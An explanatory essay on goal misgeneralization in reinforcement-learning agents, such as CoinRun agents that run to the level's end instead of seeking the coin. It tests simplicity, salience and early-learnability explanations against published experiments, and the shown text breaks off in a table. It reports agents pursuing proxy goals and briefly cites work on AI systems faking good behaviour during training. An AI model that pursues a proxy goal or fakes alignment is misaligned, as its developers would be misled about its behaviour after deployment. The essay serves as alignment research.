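# Do trained agents adopt the simplest goal that fits? Testing simplicity predictions against documented proxy goals

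## Agents that learned to pursue the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small video games. One agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level, but learned to run to the right-hand end instead. Another was rewarded for reaching the cheese in a maze, but learned to go to a corner of the maze. The reward was not faulty in either game.

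A common explanation is that neural-network training favours the simplest goal that fits the training data. There are other explanations, and judging between them requires some knowledge of how these agents learn.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action, such as a jump. The game then gives the agent a reward, a number that is usually zero and is positive when something desirable has happened. The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps observations to probabilities over actions. In the experiments discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, so learning means adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode of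 play, with later rewards usually counting for a little less.

An agent that practises on only a few levels may memorise them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how much this happens. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited, and experimenters can train agents on one set and test them on another. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did markedly worse on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). In Procgen, closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels.

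Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It is an actor-critic method, which means that the network has two outputs. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of the current situation, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. Training alternates between two phases. First the agent plays for a while under its current policy. Then the training procedure compares what happened with what the critic had estimated. The difference is the advantage, written Â, and it is positive when an action turned out better than expected. The basic rule for changing the weights θ is to move them in the direction

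ĝ = average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × Â ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In PPO, once an action's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in the direction set by the advantage, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This limits how much a single batch of experience can change the policy.

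The critic never picks an action. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the same experiments, points out that the policy can therefore take actions the critic rates as poor. Such an agent may have one apparent goal in its behaviour and another in its value estimates.

### The coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. In training, Langosco and colleagues always placed the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and nothing else gave any reward. After training on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, the agent reached the coin reliably.

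For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place that the agent could still reach. They report that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" and continues to the end of the level, though it sometimes runs into the coin on the way and picks it up. Its other skills were intact. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied the same kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Videos on the paper's project page show a CoinRun agent dodging monsters and obstacles all the way to the end, where it stays until the episode times out with no reward.

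A similar experiment used Procgen's Maze game, which puts a mouse in a generated maze, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells, with a single piece of cheese. The cheese is normally placed at random, but Langosco and colleagues kept it in the upper right corner during training and returned to random placement for testing. The mouse still went to the upper right corner. Reaching a corner of an unfamiliar maze requires the ability to solve mazes, so here too the skill had carried over.

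Both results held when training was repeated with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's initial weights and sampled levels. "The end of the level" loosely describes where the coin agent was heading, and the same experimenters ran finer tests to distinguish moving right from seeking the wall. They also found that the failure was much rarer once some training levels had the coin elsewhere.

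In these cases, unlike in ordinary failures, the agent remains competent. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the new partner skilfully, incurring repeated penalties. Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition, which requires that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They take this to mean that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task well.

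Langosco and colleagues offer a more mathematical definition, which compares two explanations of a policy's behavior in the test. The first is that the policy is pursuing one of a range of possible goals, and the second is that it merely responds to its inputs by some fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and the first explanation, on average, makes the observed behavior more probable than the second does. They checked the definition on constructed paths through a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a policy that could follow only one route and otherwise moved at random. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so the evidence for the coin and maze agents comes from their behavior.

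Neither definition refers to what happens inside the network, so saying that the mouse "has the goal" of reaching the corner means, so far, only that its behaviour fits that goal well.

### Why the reward could not separate the goals

The intended goal is the outcome that triggers the reward in training, such as reaching the coin or the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. "Go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese" because the cheese was always in the corner during training.

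Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise by sorting levels into two classes. Write V(π; level) for the return that policy π can expect in a level, scored by one goal or the other. A level is non-distinguishing when

{policies with the highest V under the proxy goal} ⊆ {policies with the highest V under the intended goal}

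On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has regret under the intended goal. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy would.

A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner, since the shortest route to one is the shortest route to the other. It is also non-distinguishing if the cheese is halfway along the only path to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner collects it on the way. If the cheese is down a side branch, the level is distinguishing. The definition is deliberately one-sided. A mouse that stopped at the halfway cheese would do badly on the corner goal, but this doesn't affect training because reaching the corner isn't rewarded.

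Two hypothetical CoinRun policies, one that seeks the coin and one that seeks the right-hand end, can make the same run on every training level, collect the same 10 points at the same moment and have zero regret. No score based on reward can then rank one above the other. In the update rule given earlier, reward enters through the advantage Â, which sets how strongly to reinforce an action. The choice between the policies must come from the other factor, ∇ log π(a | s), which depends on how the network currently turns pixels into action probabilities. A successful run therefore strengthens whatever computation produced it, whether it responded to the coin, the wall or neither. Shah and colleagues describe the general case as two settings of a network's weights that score equally well in training but differ in testing. Which one training reaches depends on chance, including the random initial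 weights, and on inductive biases, the built-in leanings of a network and its training method towards some solutions over others.

More levels of the same kind would not have helped. The agents already had 100,000, far more than Cobbe and colleagues found necessary for good performance on new levels. A conventional test set would not have exposed the problem either, because its levels would have come from the same generator, with every coin at the right-hand end. Neither training on such levels nor watching an agent play them can distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right.

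Including a few training levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal may not prevent an agent from learning the proxy. If those levels are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses so little average return that it still counts as nearly optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such policies exist under ordinary reward maximization, while expressly leaving inductive bias out of their model. Their theorem establishes that training can end at the proxy, but not why it did so with the coin and the cheese, when the intended goal fitted the data just as well.

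### Three explanations and a fair test

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn. They suggested that a proxy might be easier because it uses simpler features, because it uses features the network is biased towards, or because pursuing it brings reward more often along the way. One of these reasons can apply without the others, so it is better to state them separately.

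- **Simplicity:** among the goals that fit the training data, training tends to produce the one with the shortest description.
- **Salience:** the agent comes to rely on the cue that its network extracts most easily from the input, which is a separate matter from how well that cue predicts reward.
- **Early learnability:** the behaviour that starts to earn reward soonest is reinforced first, and it persists because nothing later in training displaces it.

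The CoinRun result fits all three explanations, which is a reason to be wary of claims that it supports one over the others. "Run right" is short to state. It also doesn't require picking out one small object on a crowded screen. And an agent that drifts right early in training will sometimes reach the coin by accident, long before it has learned what a coin looks like.

In 2021, after seeing both results, jbkjr and Langosco proposed that the agent learned to run to the end because doing so is "simple in terms of its action space", and they extended the idea to the maze. In a comment under the post, a reader writing as adamShimi objected that navigating to a maze corner seems considerably more complex than always moving right. The objection is a good one, because a route through a maze may need moves in all four directions. More generally, the length of a description depends on the language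 it is written in, so a theorist who chooses the language after seeing the behaviour can make almost any goal come out simplest. If the mouse had gone for the cheese, for example, someone could have said that "go to the yellow thing" is the simplest rule in terms of the picture.

So a fair test must rank the candidate goals without looking at which one the agent adopted. Ranking them by simplicity requires fixing a language and measuring, in advance, each goal's description length, the number of bits needed to specify it in that language. For salience, the test must measure how readily a network picks up each cue, and for early learnability, it must record which behaviour first earns reward. The most useful cases are those where the rankings disagree.

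In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, TurnTrout asked readers to predict how a related maze agent would behave and how its network worked before he published a study of it. The agent had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. One reader expected the agent to head for the top right unless the cheese was within about five squares. Recording forecasts in advance keeps people from claiming afterwards that they had known the results all along. But these forecasts come from a person's overall hunch, so they do not test any single explanation.

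*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer. Brown and Young trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then recorded which object each agent went to when offered a pair. The results support both salience and the persistence of early goals. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone, and tested it on agents that were not used to fit it. When fitted to agents with one training stage, the model successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, the study used only one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. The weight the model gives each colour and shape is also estimated from agents' observed choices, so it can predict the preferences of new agents only after being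 fitted to the behaviour of others. The model includes no measure of description length, so the study does not test the simplicity explanation.

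## The case that the simplest fitting goal wins

The update rule in PPO has no term for description length, so any preference for simple goals would have to come from somewhere else. The most developed explanation is that a simple behaviour typically takes up a far larger share of a network's possible weight settings than a complicated one does. A search through those settings is therefore more likely to end at the simple one.

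### Drawing networks at random

In a network with a fixed layout, the weights determine which function the network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this mapping from weights to functions, which they call the parameter-function map. Many different weight settings produce exactly the same function. To measure how many, they drew weights at random up to 10 billion times, without any training, and recorded the function each draw produced. The share of draws that give a function f is its prior probability, P(f). This is one way of measuring parameter volume, the share of possible weight settings that produce a given behaviour.

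Their main test network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and a single output of 0 or 1. Seven binary inputs can occur in 128 combinations, so a function here is a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. In 10 billion draws, some functions came up very often, and the frequent ones were simple. If all functions were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

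"Simple" has a definition here. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces f. A list of 128 zeros has a very short program, while most lists have none much shorter than the list itself. No algorithm can calculate K exactly, so experimenters use estimates. Valle Pérez and colleagues mostly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a method of compressing files and counts the distinct chunks needed to rebuild the list. They compared the frequencies with this bound:

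P(f) ≤ 2^−(aK(f) + b)

K(f) now stands for the estimated complexity. The number a sets how quickly the limit falls with each extra bit of complexity, and b moves the whole limit up or down. Both depend on the network's layout and the complexity measure, but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. Someone who knows the layout can give its likelier functions shorter code words, so that a function with probability P(f) gets a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The code word plus a description of the layout is enough to reconstruct the function, so K(f) can't be much more than their combined length. A function that comes up often must therefore be simple, provided that the layout itself takes few bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that ordinary networks meet this condition,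 because the recipe for running a network is much shorter than a typical function's table of outputs.

A simple function can still have a probability far below the limit, and the theory does not prove that any particular network is biased, so the bias has to be measured. In a sample of 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference, and other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tested a four-layer image network on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection. They had to approximate the probabilities instead of counting, and they measured complexity by the share of images close to a point where the network's answer changes. Probability and complexity were again strongly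 related.

### From random weights to trained ones

Nobody makes a game-playing agent by drawing weights at random. The argument therefore needs a second step, which is that training ends at each fitting function about as often as random drawing would if one threw away every draw that failed to fit. In symbols, for a training set S,

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S perfectly, and 0 if it does not

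where P(S) is the combined probability of all the functions that fit. The data decide which functions remain, and the prior decides among them.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this step directly. They trained a network a million times, each time from fresh random weights, to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 MNIST images. They described each trained network by its answers on 100 further images, so about 10^30 different functions were possible. For comparison, they took a million samples from a mathematical model of randomly drawn networks that fit the data. The model is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The 913 functions that appeared in both sets accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. For the common functions, the probabilities under training and random sampling usually agreed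 to within a factor of ten.

That is very close agreement on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it's less impressive for a choice between two goals. A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits, so if one goal is only three bits simpler than another, the details of the training method could cancel its advantage.

A correlation between simplicity and what networks learn could have some other cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, addressed this by varying the strength of the bias toward simple functions. In networks with tanh units, starting from more widely spread random weights weakens that bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs from the seven-input problem, then scored them on the other 64. The strongly biased networks did much better when the true function was simple, and both kinds did badly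 when it was very complex. The strongly biased networks also tended to settle on a function simpler than the true one. A simplicity theorist would expect the same of an agent that learns "run right" when it was rewarded for getting the coin.

The experiment also gives a reason for setting a to about 1. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. In the strongly biased networks, P(f) fell at about 2^−K, which almost exactly offset the growth in the number of functions. In the weakly biased networks, random draws mostly gave complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still some 10^25 times more likely than average.

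More recent work limits the second step. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used small image networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which made it feasible to estimate how well a typical random network that fits the training images perfectly would classify new ones. With 30 MNIST training images, the typical random network of the basic design got 28.5% of new images right, compared with 58.7% for one trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank as the data grew, but it did not close in any of the paper's comparisons.

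So gradient descent has a bias of its own, which matters most when the data leave a lot undecided. It isn't clear whether the coin agent is such a case. It trained on many levels, but none of them bore on the choice between the coin and the wall. Pakman and colleagues compared accuracy, not complexity, so their result doesn't show whether the extra bias is toward simpler functions or something else.

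Another theoretical argument for simplicity is based on the size of the weights rather than on random drawing. Many training set-ups include a penalty that keeps weights small. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of the weights amounts to a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity. If that's right, training with such a penalty would favour simple functions even where volume did not.

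The experiments above all used classifiers, which learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data as it plays, and its training usually stops after a set number of steps, whether or not it plays perfectly. The coding argument is general enough that something like it should hold for policies too, but this is an extrapolation, and the value of a could be quite different for a game-playing network.

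### Applying the argument to the coin and the cheese

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco became the first to apply simplicity to these agents, without using any of this machinery. They proposed that running to the end is "simple in terms of its action space", and called both "move right" and "go to the corner" action-space proxies. They thought the agent had replaced the reward with a simple pattern in its own movements. They took the results to show that the network's inductive biases favour a positional feature (the right-hand end or the corner) over a visual one (the coin or the cheese). An agent that always runs right can give much the same output in most situations, whereas a coin-seeker's output has to depend on where the coin is. They offered this as a hypothesis and did not measure the complexity of either policy.

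A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, argues that simpler goals take up more volume in the space of possible parameter settings, because a more complex goal takes more parameters to specify and leaves fewer free to vary. In a network with only three weights, for example, each possible setting is a point in three-dimensional space. The settings that produce a goal form a flat surface if the goal fixes one weight, but only a line if it fixes two. A search that wanders through the space is much more likely to hit the surface. The post concludes that by default an agent will adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training.

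A similar argument applies to causal models. The true chain of events in CoinRun is "move right, get the coin, get the reward". Since moving right always led to the coin in training, the shorter chain "move right, get the reward" fits the training data equally well. It has one fewer link, so a preference for short descriptions would select it.

Both arguments make the comparison too easy by setting the proxy goal against a longer goal that contains it. The forum post compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and the two causal chains are related in the same way. But the intended goal is only "go to the coin", and "go to the coin, get the reward" has exactly as many links as "move right, get the reward". Counting links can't show which of these is simpler, because that depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a coin in the picture and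 steer towards it, compared with how many it takes to keep heading right.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, on whether advanced AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, raises a further complication. The relevant quantity is the extra complexity of pursuing something once the network can already represent it. A coin agent has to see saws, enemies and gaps to survive. If the same layers also detect coins for some other purpose, such as estimating how soon the reward will come, steering towards the coin might add only a few bits. The comparison is harder still in the maze, because a mouse has to plan a route whether it is going to the corner or to the cheese, so the two policies differ only in the choice of destination.

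Carlsmith also distinguishes two senses in which an algorithm can be simple. It may be short when written in an ordinary programming language, or it may use few of the network's parameters. The volume argument needs the second sense, or something close to it. Program length also depends on the language chosen. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may be larger than the difference in length between two goals' programs.

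*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper, makes a much stronger version of the same objection. Every method of prediction corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so any method can be described as favouring simplicity by its own measure. The paper expresses doubt that it is useful to think of the preference Valle Pérez and colleagues found in their networks as a stand-in for a universal one. This is another reason to choose a measure of simplicity before looking at what agents do.

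### From a gap in bits to a share of runs

With a measure fixed in advance, the account gives numerical predictions. Suppose that f₁ is a policy that runs right and f₂ is one that seeks the coin, and that both fit the training levels perfectly. Dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other removes P(S), which is the same for both:

P(f₁ | S) / P(f₂ | S) = P(f₁) / P(f₂) ≈ 2^(a × [K(f₂) − K(f₁)])

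The constant b cancels as well, and so do any bits the policies share, such as those for jumping over saws, if they add the same amount to both lengths. This leaves only the difference between the lengths. The "≈" assumes that both probabilities are near their upper bounds, because upper bounds alone don't constrain the ratio. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that functions drawn at random typically are near the bound, but a particular policy that interests a researcher might not be.

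If a = 1 and the coin policy is five bits longer, the odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1, in favour of running right. About 3 training runs in 100 should then produce an agent that seeks the coin. The table repeats the calculation for other differences in length and for a network with a weaker bias.

| Extra bits for the coin policy | Odds for running right, a = 1 | Coin-seekers per 100 runs | Odds for running right, a = 0.5 | Coin-seekers per 100 runs |
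|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33 | 1.4 to 1 | 41 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 11 | 2.8 to 1 | 26 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 3 | 5.7 to 1 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1 | 32 to 1 | 3 |

The account therefore predicts how often each goal appears when training is repeated with different random seeds. It predicts that the simplest goal will win every time only if the gap is large. This makes a handful of runs weak evidence. With a five-bit gap, ten runs would all produce right-runners 74% of the time, and even with a three-bit gap they would do so 31% of the time. If 300 runs produced no coin-seeker, one could be reasonably confident that the true share of coin-seekers was below 1%, which corresponds to a gap of at least 6.6 bits if a = 1. The 2022 forum post suggested an experiment on about this scale, training a few hundred instances of a network and looking at the spread of final solutions, but its writers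 didn't have time to run it.

A complication is that many policies can pursue the same goal. Some seek the coin directly and others by roundabout routes, and the probability of the goal is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of rival goals also add up. If 32 other goals fitted the training levels and each was five bits longer than "run right", together they would be as likely as "run right", and half the runs would end with one of them. This isn't far-fetched, because the number of functions grows with complexity about as fast as their individual probabilities fall. It is therefore safer to predict that the simplest fitting goal is the most likely single outcome than that most agents will adopt it.

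### Breaking ties or trading against reward

So far, simplicity has served only to choose among policies that do equally well in training. This tie-breaking version of the account follows from the formula for P(f | S), which gives zero probability to any function that makes a mistake. In the other version, simplicity is traded against reward, so a simple policy can win even if a more complex one would score somewhat better.

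Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give an exact form of the trade-off for classifiers. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first send a model and then correct its errors, and the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest. On average, the part of the cost that depends on the choice of model is

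L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe model p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. The first term is paid once and the second grows with the data. A crude model that uses a misleading cue can therefore be best when examples are few, and a more complex and accurate one takes over when

N > (difference in L) / (difference in D)

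If the better model takes five more bits to describe and saves a hundredth of a bit per example, the switch from the simpler model comes at 500 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on images of digits that contained three clues to the label. Shape determined the label, colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and a small watermark was a reliable but complicated one that would fail in new surroundings. As the data grew, trained networks moved from one clue to another in the order the theory predicts. More data did not always help, because it could move a network from colour to shape and later from shape to the watermark. They estimated L by tracking how efficiently a learner predicts each new example as it trains. This avoids an arbitrary choice of programming language, but a clue that a network picks up easily will also count as simple, so the measure is poorly suited to separating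 simplicity from salience.

The two versions make the same prediction for ordinary CoinRun. The coin policy and the right-running policy score the same on every training level, so the second term cancels for any N and only description length remains. The predictions differ when the two policies score differently on some training levels.

On the strict tie-breaking version, a single such level should in principle rule out the right-running policy, however simple it is, because that policy no longer has the best score. An agent that kept running right after training on levels that penalised doing so would be evidence against this version. A defender could reply that training rarely finds the very best policy, and that policies within some small margin of the best should count as tied. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that a proxy policy would then count as tied, however small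 the margin, if distinguishing levels are rare enough.

If the trade-off version is right, the number of distinguishing levels needed should rise with the gap in bits. adamShimi suggested this relation in the 2021 comment that questioned the maze example, but was puzzled that CoinRun agents needed rather few randomly placed coins to learn the intended goal, even though "go right" looks much simpler than "find the coin". It would count against the trade-off version if further work found no relation between the size of the gap and the amount of correction needed, or if the proxy remained as more and more distinguishing levels were added. The trade-off version is also incomplete, because Marty and colleagues measure both of their terms in bits, whereas an agent's errors reduce its reward, and their theory doesn't specify how to convert between reward and bits. The free-energy formula makes a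 similar trade-off, with the local learning coefficient in place of description length.

An experiment could separate the trade-off from tie-breaking with a margin by increasing the total number of levels while keeping the share of distinguishing levels constant, say at 1 in 1,000. The average reward that right-runners lose would stay the same, so if policies within a fixed margin count as tied, right-runners should remain as common as before. Under the trade-off, the total reward they lose would keep growing, and training should eventually produce coin-seekers instead.

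A goal that wins in most runs would count against both versions if a rival scored at least as well and was simpler by a measure chosen beforehand. Carlsmith points out that if training selects hard for simplicity and the route it takes doesn't matter, an agent should end up with the simplest goal that fits, even if nothing in training drew attention to it. His example is a system trained to collect gold coins that ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen, because hydrogen happened to be the simplest thing to aim for. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that we can ignore the route. A commenter on the 2022 post had a similar doubt and suggested looking at the order in which things are learned. The goals that agents have adopted in these games, such as the end of the level and the corner of the maze, were places they reached repeatedly in training.

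## The case that the most noticeable cue wins

The simplicity account ranks whole policies by how long they take to describe, whereas the salience account starts with the network's input, which in these games is a grid of pixels. Some features of a picture, such as a patch of bright colour, take very little computation to extract, while others, such as the outline of a small object, take more. If an agent relies on whichever cue is easiest to extract, it will follow that cue in a new setting, even if another cue predicted reward just as well or better in training.

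### Shortcuts in image classifiers

The idea comes mainly from research on image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them does well on most photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach. Another network appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

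Their simplest demonstration resembles the cheese maze. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) was each enough to tell them apart. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once location stopped being informative, because it had learned to use location and ignore the objects' appearance.

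Geirhos and colleagues think shortcuts are easier for networks to learn, and they trace this to the network's architecture, its training data, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method. The stars and moons example shows how much the architecture matters. That network was fully connected, meaning each unit in a layer received input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Whether a cue is salient therefore depends on the kind of network.

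*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. A fair test therefore needs a measure of salience that doesn't depend on what the trained network does, and the same is true of description length.

### Separating availability from predictivity

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found one such measure. They made pictures of objects that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and ran them through untrained convolutional networks with random weights. They then fitted a linear classifier to the activity in the upper layers to see how accurately it could recover each feature. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

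Next they trained networks on pictures in which two features both predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. The order was the same before training, so someone who had examined only the untrained networks could have predicted the result.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that a network can rely on an easy cue over a more predictive one. In this experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list carried a feature that a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a feature that requires at least two layers. The network relied on the easier feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the harder one matched it 90% of the time.

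Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two properties independently. They call them predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Availability is what salience means here. They built each input x, a list of 100 numbers, from two features:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

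Here z_s is the "shortcut" feature and z_c is the "core" feature. Each w is a fixed random direction in input space, and each α sets how strongly its feature appears in the input. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent but adds no information about the label, so an ideal statistical classifier would not change its answers. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured a network's shortcut bias as its reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

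Researchers trained networks on sets of 3,200 examples, with the core feature's predictivity fixed at 90%, and averaged the results of ten runs for each setting. When the shortcut was equally predictive, the networks favoured whichever feature was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, the bias was clear when the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the core feature's amplitude. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks without nonlinear units had little bias.

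In images, a difference much smaller than 64-fold was enough to bias a network towards the less predictive feature. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions and used the colour of each to encode one feature. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, to predict the label. When the features were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew as the circle got larger. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. Results were similar for photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey all made networks more likely to classify by the bird.

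They also derived a rule for an idealised case, a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs). Such a network relies more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is a feature's amplitude and μ increases with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of about 1.28, and 85% to about 1.04. The less predictive feature should therefore win once its amplitude is about 24% greater. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts only the direction of the bias, which could be very small. Still, it makes the trade-off explicit, and no such bias appears in the corresponding linear network.

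Prominence matters partly because of how gradient descent works. It changes each weight in proportion to the signal coming in through that weight, so a network learns to use a strong signal sooner than a weak one. Once the strong signal produces correct answers, little error remains to drive learning about the weak one. Something similar should happen in PPO. When an agent reaches its reward about as reliably as the critic expects, the advantage Â is close to zero, so there is little pressure to learn a second cue.

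### The yellow gem and the red line

None of these experiments involved an agent pursuing a goal. The main test on agents is a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In their cheese maze, the intended goal was an object and the proxy was a place. In the second experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random positions, so no location could serve as a proxy. They then tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem, which matched the training target's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape.

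The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. If the designer wanted an agent that seeks lines, this is goal misgeneralization. The salience account predicts this behaviour without relying on hindsight, since Hermann and Lampinen had already found that colour was easier than shape to extract from untrained networks.

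But in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reran the experiment with the original code and found that the two objects were not equally visible. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. In the largest mazes, this leaves each square only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the line used in training.

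Suppose the objects vanish independently at those rates, and an agent goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random if it can see both or neither. By a rough calculation, it would reach the gem first about 65% of the time without preferring either colour or shape. If it always chose the gem when both were visible, the figure would be about 85%. The observed 89% is closer to the second figure, so visibility alone probably doesn't explain the result, but it does make the result weaker evidence than it first appears.

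### Retraining the agent a thousand times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze without these flaws. It was always 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours and kept both shapes visible. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

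They tested each agent on 1,000 new levels and recorded which object it reached first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% rate as a full preference. They used average episode length to check that agents were still competent. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one that moved at random took about 96.

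They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred it to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their competence.

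Valuing colour over shape would not explain why a green line does better than a red one, since neither is yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain the difference by how computers store pictures. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. The table shows what each grid contains when the objects are on a black background.

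| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line | nothing |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
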